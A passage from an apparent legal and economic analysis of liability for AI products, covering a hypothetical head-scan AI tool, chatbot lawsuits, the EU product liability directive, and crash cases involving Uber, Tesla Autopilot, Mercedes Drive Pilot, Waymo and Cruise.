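A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack in the glass. The maker is liable even if it ran the factory with great care. The head-scan tool would have such a defect if a hospital received a corrupted copy of the model. These claims should be rare because copies of a program are normally identical. A developer that logs which version ran at which hospital can quickly check whether a bad copy was the cause.

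A design defect is present in every copy of a product because the flaw is in the design. A design defect claim fits best if the developer trained the model on very few images from scanner B. Courts once applied strict liability to these claims too, but most now weigh the design's risks against its benefits, which is close to asking whether the developer took reasonable care.

A product has a warning defect if the maker fails to disclose a risk that users would not notice. A developer that knew about scanner B could have told hospitals, which could then have stopped relying on the tool for those images. With medical products, warning the doctor is usually enough. The duty can continue after the sale, so a developer that tests its model carefully before release may still have to warn customers if complaints about scanner B arrive six months later. The duty also covers serious risks the developer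 should have known about, so a developer that ignores the complaints may still be liable.

### Pointing to a better design

Mello and Guha reported that most states require the patient to show a reasonable, safer alternative design, though Sharkey thinks few courts have adopted the strictest version of that test. Even under a looser test, a patient has a stronger case if he can describe a design that would have prevented his injury and kept the tool useful.

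Suppose misses on scanner B injure six patients a year across all the hospitals that use the tool, at $500,000 each. The patients' lawyers might propose these alternatives:

| Alternative design | Yearly cost | Injuries prevented | Losses avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject images from scanner B and tell the radiologist | $50,000 | 3 | $1.5m |
| Lower the alert threshold for scanner B | $50,000 | 4 | $2.0m |
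| Retrain the model on more images from scanner B | $800,000 | 5 | $2.5m |

The lower threshold would cost $50,000 in radiologists' time, because it would produce 2,000 extra false alarms that each take five minutes to review at $300 an hour. All three designs have benefits greater than their costs, and a patient needs to prove only one. Retraining would prevent the most injuries, but it is the hardest to prove because an expert would have to show how a model that nobody has built would have performed. An expert can test the lower threshold by running the existing model again.

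Design claims therefore tend to concern features that lawyers can easily describe and experts easily test. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the feature was a default start time in a drop-down menu. A developer that expects such claims has good reason to review its defaults, thresholds and screens, but less reason to collect better training data.

The patient must also show that the alternative would have helped him. Suppose the tool raises an alert when its suspicion score reaches 0.50, and it gave his scan 0.42. A threshold of 0.40 would have caught his bleed. If the score had been 0.05, no sensible threshold would have caught it. Stored scores would help the patient in the first case and the developer in the second. A developer that doesn't know which case it will face may be tempted not to store them.

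### Whether software is a product

These rules apply only if the tool is a product. Strict liability developed for mass-produced goods, and courts were reluctant to extend it to professionals who sell their judgement, such as doctors and architects. They also hesitated to apply it to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, people became severely ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. It distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them directly, like a tool.

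Software resembles both the guide and the chart. An influential summary of US law, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, compares mass-marketed software to goods and custom software to a service. By that reasoning, Sharkey suggests, ChatGPT looks like a product, while a model tuned on one law firm's documents looks more like a service. This could be awkward in medicine, because a developer that adapted its model to each hospital's scanners might reduce missed bleeds and also strengthen its argument that it was selling a service. Sharkey would prefer courts to look for the cheapest cost avoider.

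The best-known ruling on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. His mother sued the developer, its founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks, characters programmed with human mannerisms, and no way for users to exclude indecent content.

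The judge also allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a defective component, based on allegations that it had supplied technology and helped integrate it. The companies argued that the First Amendment barred all the claims, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

Rulings of this kind assume that the claimant's allegations are true, so this one did not establish that the app was defective or caused the death. Other courts don't have to follow it. In July 2025 the judge declined to certify it for an early appeal, according to the National Law Review, and Character.AI has since settled claims against the company. Under the same reasoning, a patient suing over the head-scan tool would have a stronger case if they complained about a threshold or a default than if they complained only that a written report contained wrong information.

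AI companies still dispute that product law covers their chatbots. In February 2026 a California judge brought together a group of suits against OpenAI as the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in those proceedings, the National Law Review reports. It has also asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, partly by arguing that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In another suicide case, Google argued that a chatbot's outputs change too much to be a suitable target for product claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

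A company that wins that argument may still be liable. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes a March 2026 case in which a California court did not extend product liability to social media features, yet the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing them. Because most courts judge designs by something close to reasonable care, whether something counts as a product may matter less for design claims than the companies' efforts suggest. It matters more for manufacturing defects, where liability is strict, and for claims against component suppliers.

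Congress could settle the question. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would class AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers under federal law for defective designs and missing warnings. It would also bar developers from using contracts to waive those rights. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The RISE Act would push design in nearly the opposite direction by giving some developers immunity when a professional uses their product. Either bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

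### When federal approval blocks a claim

A developer of a medical device may have another defence, called pre-emption, under which federal law overrides a state-law claim. Whether this defence is available depends on how the device reached the market. Makers of the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, must go through premarket approval, which requires them to give the FDA scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness. Makers of most moderate-risk devices use an easier route, called 510(k), which requires them to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

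In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks state claims about the features the FDA has reviewed, which usually include the design. Some claims survive, particularly those about manufacturing. The ruling does not protect 510(k) devices. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) found that the litigation rate for devices with premarket approval fell after the ruling, compared with high-risk 510(k) devices.

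Most AI devices, including software that flags brain bleeds, have come through the 510(k) route, so their developers usually cannot rely on *Riegel*. LumineticsCore, which screens for diabetic eye disease, took a third route called De Novo, which the FDA uses for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. *Riegel* did not address that route. Software exempt from device regulation has no FDA approval to rely on. A developer who keeps a doctor in the workflow of a drug-dosing tool to qualify for that exemption avoids the cost of FDA review but gives up any chance of protection under *Riegel*.

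### The EU's new directive

European law is clearer about software. The EU's revised product liability directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), covers software whether it runs on a hospital's own computers or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a major modification, including one that results from an AI system's continued learning, can make an older product count as new.

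The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover discrimination by itself. It also does not apply to open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for its defects.

A patient does not have to describe a better design. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Suppose a patient in an EU hospital is injured because the tool missed a bleed on an image from scanner B. The case could go like this:

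1. The patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as the missed bleed and other hospitals' complaints about scanner B.
2. The court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results for each make of scanner. It can require the developer to compile the evidence and present it in an understandable form, while protecting trade secrets.
3. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the tool was defective.
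4. If it does comply, but the case is still too technical for the patient to prove without excessive difficulty, he needs to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was likely to have caused the injury, depending on which he cannot prove. The court then presumes the missing element.
5. The developer can try to rebut any presumption.

Under step 4, the patient does not have to explain how the AI works or why its workings make the case hard to prove. He must still prove that he suffered the damage. A court will also presume causation if the product is defective and such a defect typically causes that kind of injury.

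The directive limits how much a clinician's sign-off protects the developer. A manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by adding a warning, and it must allow for foreseeable lapses of concentration. If a defective tool and a careless radiologist together injure a patient, the radiologist's carelessness does not reduce what the developer owes, although national law may let the developer recover some of it from the radiologist or hospital. A contract cannot limit the patient's claim either. The developer can still argue that the public is entitled to expect less from a tool that only assists a radiologist than from one that works alone. Evidence that radiologists catch the tool's mistakes would strengthen that argument.

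The directive can also make a developer liable for a defect that arises after the sale, for example because scanner B came out a year after the tool. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably arose after it released the product. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software within its control, or from a lack of updates needed to keep that software safe. Software is within its control if it is able to supply updates. The directive does not require a developer to supply them, but one that could have fixed the problem and did not may have to pay for the resulting injuries. The examples in the directive's preamble concern cybersecurity, so courts will have to decide how far this rule applies to a model that only needs retraining.

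A developer can also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the developer controlled the product, unless a member state has removed this defence. A company that updates its software for years must therefore keep up with new research.

The US and EU rules reward different behaviour:

| | US product law | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
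| Logging | Stored scores can show whether a different threshold would have caught the bleed | A court presumes a defect if the product lacks logging functions that the law requires |
| Monitoring | A developer may have to warn customers about serious risks it discovers, or should have discovered, after the sale | A developer can be liable for faults that become discoverable while it controls the software |
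| Updating | A redesign during a lawsuit may help prove that the old version was defective | An update does not by itself prove that the old version was defective, but failing to supply a safety update can lead to liability |

The logging presumption may have little effect on medical AI at first. Bauer notes that the EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk obligations for AI in products such as medical devices until August 2028. Until then, a patient would have to find another law that required the missing logs.

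Bauer also reports that the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, in February 2025 and has not proposed a replacement. The directive would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims, including those against organisations that use AI. European patients will therefore get help with proof when they sue a developer for a defective product, but not when they sue a hospital for carelessness. This should make the developer the more attractive defendant when both contributed to an injury.

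### Does product liability improve design or suppress it?

A company that expects to pay for injuries can make its product safer or stop selling it. In 1993 the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared large US manufacturers' research spending with their liability insurance costs in the 1980s. They estimated that liability raised research intensity by about 15% at average liability costs and lowered it at very high costs. The link was stronger for research on products than on production processes, which fits the idea that firms were responding to design claims. But the study compared different firms and did not follow a change in the law, so part of the link may exist because complicated products need more research and attract more lawsuits.

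*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) found the opposite effect in medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its products. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic and had far more money. A maker of silicone breast implants also went bankrupt, and its suppliers faced similar suits. Big suppliers began to withdraw from the whole implant market, including parts unrelated to jaws or breasts.

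Galasso and Luo compared implant patents with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because demand for those might have fallen anyway. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. US firms' implant patenting also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which had better access to foreign suppliers, so the decline probably wasn't due to a general loss of interest in implants. The suppliers' own polymer patenting did not fall. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the benefit of any injuries avoided.

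These findings are compatible because the companies had different options. A manufacturer can often make its product safer, and it has a whole business to protect. A supplier may earn very little from a risky customer. Suppose a company licenses its AI model to a small head-scan developer for $100,000 a year, with a 1% chance each year of a $20 million verdict against the company. Its expected loss is $200,000 a year, so it does better to cancel the licence, even if the tool would prevent injuries that cost far more than that. The head-scan developer might respond to the same risk by paying for a better model, because it has no other product to sell. But if its liability rose so high that it could not survive one lawsuit, it might give up too, which would fit Viscusi and Moore's result at very high costs.

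In their later study, Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020 and looked at about 215,000 actual lawsuits, which federal courts had grouped into 37 large proceedings. In the product categories that drew lawsuits, a firm had a 37% chance of applying to the FDA for a new device in a year without active litigation. That chance fell by about 40% while the firm was being sued, which lasted seven years on average. Competitors in the same category cut back about half as much. Applications recovered from around the second year after the litigation ended, and firms did not cut back in other product categories.

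Devices introduced during and after the litigation appeared safer, with deaths and injuries making up a smaller share of their reported problems. However, Galasso and Luo did not know how often doctors used each device, so they could not calculate injury rates. Firms also filed more safety-related patents during the litigation, which suggests that they were working on improvements even as they introduced fewer products. They may have delayed releasing these improvements partly because lawyers can use a safer redesign as evidence against the old version.

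For two decades the FDA kept 5.8 million reports of device problems out of its public database. The study also found that public reports were associated with more lawsuits, but hidden ones were not. An AI developer that publishes its errors might therefore expect more lawsuits than one that keeps them private, even if its product is no more dangerous.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to software. A developer can correct a threshold in every hospital within days, so a seven-year delay would be harder to justify and perhaps more harmful. Patents and FDA applications also miss much of the work that makes software safer, such as cleaning data and redesigning screens. A head-scan developer that loses its model supplier may be able to switch to a model with publicly available weights, an option implant makers did not have with polymers. The developer would have to validate the tool again,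 however.

Galasso and Luo mention that suppliers might withdraw from AI as they did from implants, since many companies building on shared technology are small and could go bankrupt. Congress could exempt model suppliers, as it exempted the makers of implant materials. But a materials supplier like DuPont could do little to make a jaw implant safer, whereas the company that trained a model may be the only one able to fix it. An exemption might keep the model on the market but remove one of the supplier's reasons to improve it.

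## Drivers, manufacturers and the handover of control in automated cars

Someone supervising an automated car may have a second or two to decide whether it is wrong, after an hour in which it made no mistakes, whereas a radiologist can take a few minutes to decide whether an AI tool is wrong. Who pays after a crash depends largely on whether the car maker chooses to have the driver watch the road the whole time, ask the driver for help only occasionally, or do without a driver.

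### Who is supposed to be watching the road

SAE International, an engineering body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Three of these levels matter most for liability.

| | Level 2: supervised assistance | Level 3: conditional automation | Level 4: driverless operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car | Steers, accelerates and brakes | Drives itself in set conditions and asks a person to take over when it must | Drives itself in set conditions and stops safely if it cannot continue |
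| The person | Watches the road constantly | May look away, but must take over when asked | Rides as a passenger, or is not there |
| Who usually answers for a crash | The driver, and sometimes the maker for a defective design | The maker for faults while the car drives, the driver after a proper handover | The company that built or runs the car |
| Main design controls | Driver monitoring, warnings, limits on where the system works | Speed limits, road limits, takeover time | Remote assistance, fleet monitoring, a limited service area |

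The entries on who is responsible describe tendencies, and an owner's insurer may pay first at any level. A car's level depends on both what it can do and what the maker tells the driver to do. A company can sell very capable software as Level 2 and leave the driver responsible, much as a medical developer can require a doctor to sign off at the end of a workflow.

### The operator in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing a driverless car, but a safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to intervene if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, concluded that Vasquez had been looking at her phone.

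The NTSB also found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the software to delay emergency braking for one second to avoid braking for false alarms. The company had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

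In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The outcome resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, although watching the road was Vasquez's job. Uber had settled civil claims with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

When Uber resumed testing on public roads that December, it put two people in each car again, monitered them more closely and left the cars' factory-installed automatic braking on. By then Arizona had suspended its tests and federal investigators were examining its software, so it is hard to say how much the prospect of paying damages contributed to these changes.

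### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In 2025 a Florida jury considered how far a carmaker should be liable when a driver stops watching the road. The facts come from the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). In April 2019 George McGee was driving home to Key Largo in a Tesla Model S, using a Level 2 system called Autopilot. Autopilot had limited the car to 45 mph, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it.

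The car went through a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not brake or sound a warning. McGee accepted that he was responsible for driving safely. He also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

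The plaintiffs' case relied on two kinds of design control:

- Driver monitoring. In three months of ownership McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts", in which the car turned off Autopilot because he was inattentive. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. An expert proposed disabling the steering feature for a week after three strikeouts.
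- Road limits. The owner's manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers use it on county roads like this one. According to the plaintiffs, General Motors already prevented drivers from using its Super Cruise system outside the conditions it was built for.

Tesla replied that industry guidance let the driver decide when and where to use a Level 2 system. It also argued that McGee might have reached for his phone in any car, and the plaintiffs' experts accepted that this was possible. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, adds that camera monitoring and road limits were not standard in 2019. It also warns that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane could make cars brake for things that aren't there and cause rear-end collisions. That is a serious objection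 to the braking proposal, but it doesn't apply to a longer lockout, since Tesla already had a lockout and a driver could cancel it by stopping for a moment.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* explains that McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. Compensatory damages were about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

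The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The appeal was still pending in July, when the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the judgment. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that if the court declines, they want it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. That limit would reduce punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

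Tesla may pay less for crashes involving inattentive drivers than the $243 million award suggests. Marquette points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most states a driver who was 67% responsible would recover nothing. Tesla could therefore pay nothing for a driver's death involving the same weakness in driver monitoring that could cost it $243 million if the car hit a bystander.

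Tesla's handling of the evidence may also have affected the punitive award, though the jury did not explain it. There were suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted crash data, and Electrek reports that the judge later sanctioned the company after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. A company deciding what its cars should record would have to consider how jurors might view a missing record.

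Tesla made the main change to Autopilot's monitoring before the verdict. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, had found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and Tesla responded in December 2023 with a recall that strengthened the system's warnings and controls. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought the new controls would probably have suspended McGee's use of Autopilot on the day of the crash. The recall did not restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, and NHTSA opened another investigation after 20 further crashes. The *Benavides* suit began in 2021, so liability may have played some part in the recall, but the regulator's role is much clearer.

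### Would drivers take less care if the maker paid?

If manufacturers paid for every Level 2 crash, drivers might watch the road even less. Suppose a year of close attention costs a driver $500 in effort and boredom, and prevents $600 of expected harm to other people and $300 to himself. The attention is worthwhile overall because it prevents $900 of harm. The table shows what he would do under different arrangements if he cared only about his own costs.

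| Who pays for harm to others | Driver's saving from paying attention | Does he watch? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver pays all of it | $900 | Yes |
| Driver pays 67%, maker pays 33% | about $700 | Yes |
| Maker pays all of it | $300 | No |
| Driver is liable but insured, and his premiums rise by a fifth of the harm | $420 | No |

The last row is probably closest to ordinary driving. An insured driver may already have too little financial reason to pay attention, so moving liability to the maker would reduce that incentive less than it first appears. McGee, for example, was legally responsible for driving the car when he received his 23 strikeouts.

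A lockout gives the driver a reason to watch the road regardless of who pays for crashes, because he loses a feature he likes if he stops watching. How much the maker will spend on lockouts depends on its share of the liability. In this example, a maker that paid for all harm to others would spend up to $600 a year per car on cameras and lockouts that kept drivers attentive, while one that paid for 33% of that harm would spend up to about $200.

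Drivers also adapt to the behaviour a system checks. In a study published in 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, followed 14 people who used Autopilot for a month. The drivers quickly learned to respond to reminders before the warnings escalated, and some then went back to what they had been doing. A system that checks for hands on the wheel can therefore train people to touch the wheel. A camera that tracks their eyes makes it harder to avoid warnings without looking at the road, though drivers can still look ahead while thinking about something else.

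Xuan Di, Xu Chen and Eric Talley modelled a related problem in 2020, in which people driving ordinary cars share the road with automated ones. Drivers in their model take less care as the road becomes safer, and a well-chosen liability rule can offset some of that effect. The result is theoretical and concerns only drivers of ordinary cars. To measure how drivers respond when the manufacturer takes responsibility, researchers would need a product whose manufacturer had done so. The best candidate was a Mercedes system, but few people ever used it.

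### What Mercedes promised

Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, in Germany in 2022 and in the United States the following year. At first, the driver could look away from the road only in slow traffic on approved motorways in good conditions, at up to 60 km/h (40 mph in the US). Mercedes later raised the German limit to 95 km/h.

Press reports in 2022 said that Mercedes would accept legal responsibility for crashes while its automated system was driving. The company later explained, more narrowly, that it would answer under product liability law if a fault in the system caused the crash, and that the driver still had to take over when asked or when something was obviously wrong. Philip Koopman, a researcher in automated-vehicle safety, argued that many reports had overstated the promise. In Germany, the car's registered keeper is also strictly liable to other people,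 and compulsory insurance normally covers that liability. A victim could therefore collect from the keeper's insurer, which might then try to recover the money from Mercedes.

The speed limit is closely connected to the handover. United Nations rules for systems of this kind give the driver at least ten seconds to take over, as the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* explains. If the driver does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe stop. A car covers this distance in ten seconds:

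| Speed | Distance in ten seconds |
|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m |

The car must deal with whatever happens in that distance, so a higher speed limit requires better sensors and software, and exposes the maker to more serious crashes. Ten seconds may also be too short for some people. In a simulator study that Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton published in 2017, 26 drivers took from about two to 26 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. Besides taking the wheel, someone who has been watching a film needs to work out what is happening on the road.

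Mercedes has dropped Drive Pilot from the revised S-Class. WardsAuto reports that the 2026 model will instead have supervised "Level 2++" assistance in the US, while the company works on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h) and on a driverless car. S&P Global (2026) reports that the car maker Stellantis shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025. S&P Global attributes the industry's move towards supervised systems mainly to liability, development costs and regulation.

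The two companies' cases give less support to the liability explanation. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* mentions rising costs, limited usefulness and changes among suppliers. Stellantis cited cost, difficulty validating the system and weak demand. A feature that works mainly in motorway traffic jams would be hard to sell regardless of who paid for crashes. Liability probably made the decision easier, because a supervised system can work on far more roads and leaves the driver responsible for watching them.

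### Britain's rules for the handover

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes it much clearer when responsibility passes between person and car. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, ready to intervene immediately. A Level 2 system does not qualify, however well it drives, because it relies on a driver to monitor it. According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the Act is expected to be fully in force in the second half of 2027.

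Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually a company, which is responsible for making sure the vehicle continues to meet the standard. The entity must be of good repute and have enough money. The authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances each self-driving feature may operate, and whether the feature needs a person in the car who can take over.

That person is the "user-in-charge". He must be licensed, sober, awake and in the driving seat, but he need not watch the road. He may use the car's built-in screen, though not a mobile phone. If the car needs him to drive, it issues a transition demand, which must work like this:

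1. The car asks him to take over in a way that anyone who could legally be in charge, including a person with a disability, can perceive.
2. It keeps driving safely and legally for long enough for him to prepare and take control.
3. It gives another signal when the time runs out.
4. If he has not taken over, it deals with the situation safely, for example by stopping.

Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. Suppose a car issues a transition demand and allows ten seconds. The rules would probably apply as follows:

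| Seconds after the demand | What happens | Is the user protected? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The car, still driving itself, runs a red light | Yes |
| 9 | He has just taken over, and the car's earlier driving leads to an offence | Yes, if a careful driver could not have avoided it |
| 12 | He has ignored the demand, and the car stops safely where stopping is an offence | Probably not |
| 12 | He has ignored the demand, and the car runs a red light instead of stopping safely | Probably, because the car should have handled the missed handover |

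The protection does not cover unpaid tolls, illegal parking once he has left the car, or use outside the authorised conditions if he knows someone has tampered with the equipment to allow it. To use the protection, he must prove that he was the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the transition period had not ended. He will need an accurate record of when the car issued the demand and when he took control, and the company may hold the only copy. The Act partly addresses this problem by requiring authorisations to make it possible to tell which feature was engaged at any moment.

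A separate law, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, covers compensation. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person and can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable, such as the maker. An injured pedestrian does not have to prove that the software was defective, but the insurer may have to when it pursues the maker. The pressure on the maker will therefore depend on whether insurers can get the data and win those claims. An insurer with hundreds of similar crashes would have a better chance of finding a pattern than one injured person.

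The 2018 Act also gives owners a reason to keep their software current. An insurer may refuse to cover an insured person's own injuries if they resulted directly from his failure to install an update that he knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. If the crash injures someone else, the insurer must pay and may then recover the money from him. A company that installed updates automatically would spare its customers this risk, but it could not blame anyone else if an update was missed.

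The government has not yet decided how long the transition period should be. The Department for Transport asked for evidence on this in December 2025, and its June 2026 draft safety principles leave the handover to later rules (*Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation*). A short period would make these cars easier to build but would make users responsible sooner. A long one would protect users but might require cars to drive more slowly or sense further ahead.

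### When nobody is in the driving seat

When a driverless car crashes, the jury has no driver in that car to hold 67% responsible. Other road users may still be at fault, but the company can no longer blame someone it had asked to watch the road. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, develops the driving software and runs its own fleet, so it also avoids the divided incentives of the hospital and the developer in the head-scan example. If Waymo pays for crashes, it can choose between better software and closer monitoring based on which prevents more harm for the money.

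When a Waymo car encounters something confusing, such as a blocked lane, it can still request guidance from a remote worker while its software controls the steering and brakes. If the worker is an employee and gives bad advice, the company will usually be vicariously liable, and it may be liable regardless for its own poor training or staffing. The company therefore gains little by blaming the worker and has more reason to make the advice useful.

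The British Act will require a licensed operator to oversee driverless journeys and detect and respond to problems. Using a car with neither a driver nor a licensed operator can lead to two years in prison, or a life sentence if the car kills someone. These penalties should discourage people from sending out an unsupervised car, but they give no guidance on how many remote workers a safe fleet needs.

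Waymo's record suggests that driverless cars can be much safer than human drivers on the roads where they operate. A study by the company's researchers, covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, found 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. Claims are a closer measure of what a liable company would pay, but they can miss injuries for which nobody makes a claim.

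Neither study shows that liability made the cars safer. Waymo also needs permits, and a serious crash could reduce public trust in the company. The history of Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, suggests that permits can matter much more than damages. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

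California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because it believed the company had withheld information about the crash. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software and reportedly paid the woman between $8 million and $12 million. In December 2024 General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxi business, citing cost and competition. The crash was not the only reason for that decision. Even the highest reported settlement was only about a thousandth of what General Motors had spent on Cruise.

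Regulators can also use permits to respond to a near miss, when nobody has an injury to sue over. Under the British Act, the government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the vehicle commits a traffic infraction. A company therefore has reason to fix a car that runs red lights before it hits anyone. A recall, by contrast, can require the company to repair cars already on the road. Liability still matters for dangers that regulators have missed, and it gives the company a reason to keep improving once it has met the minimum standard.

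### Three proposals for cars that drive themselves

US legal scholars have proposed several ways to deal with crashes once software does most of the driving. These proposals mainly cover cars that do not need a driver to keep watch, so they would not have settled who should pay in *Benavides*.

Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin argued in 2019 that makers of highly automated cars should pay for injuries that arise from using them, whether or not the cars are defective. Makers would finance a fund, and victims would generally claim from it instead of suing, which would avoid expensive disputes over why a neural network failed to brake. The scheme would begin once such cars made up about a quarter of registered vehicles.

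The main objection is that makers would pay for some crashes they could not have prevented, such as those in which a pedestrian runs out from behind a van. This would raise the price of automated cars, even if they were safer than the cars they replaced. The effect on design would depend on how the fund charged its members. If every maker paid the same amount per car, a company that halved its crashes would pay for the whole improvement but share the savings with its competitors.

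Mark Geistfeld argued in 2017 that existing product liability law, combined with federal safety regulation, could govern automated cars. All cars running the same software share, in effect, the same driver, so a court can judge the design by the record of the whole fleet. He suggested that a design would be reasonably safe if testing before sale showed the cars were at least twice as safe as conventional ones. The maker would also have to warn buyers about the remaining risk, and would be strictly liable if a car malfunctioned.

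This would give makers a clear target, but a fleet with a good average can still have a flaw that would be cheap to fix. Suppose a fleet has 80% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and a $1 million software change would prevent another $5 million of injuries a year. A strictly liable company would save $4 million in the first year by making the change, but liability would give a company that had already satisfied the court's test no reason to make it.

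Steven Shavell's earlier work showed why ordinary liability rules cannot lead everyone to choose the right level of activity. In 2020 he proposed that damages for crashes between automated cars should go to the state. Suppose two automated cars from different companies collide, and each side loses $100,000. Under ordinary strict liability, each side pays for the other's loss and is compensated for its own. Each therefore bears $100,000, although the crash cost $200,000 in total.

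If the payments go to the state, each side bears its own loss and pays another $100,000, so each faces the full $200,000. A precaution that costs one side $150,000 for every crash it prevents would then be worth taking, as it should be. People would buy insurance for their own injuries. A company that built and ran both cars and was liable for everyone's injuries would already face the whole cost, so the case for Shavell's rule is weaker in a city where one fleet dominates.

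Automated cars could report their own crashes, which would partly answer Guerra and colleagues' objection that uncompensated victims would not sue. But the reports would come from the companies that would have to pay, so the state would need access to the cars' records and a way to check that they were complete. Voters might also resent a rule under which the government collects damages while injured people rely on insurance they bought themselves.

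## When the hospital or other deploying organisation is liable

Most hospitals, unlike Waymo, buy their AI from another company. The hospital with the head-scan tool controls its scanners, its staff and the order in which staff read the scans, but it cannot retrain the model. Several legal scholars would still make hospitals pay for more of the injuries involving AI. They call this enterprise liability, but use the term for two different rules.

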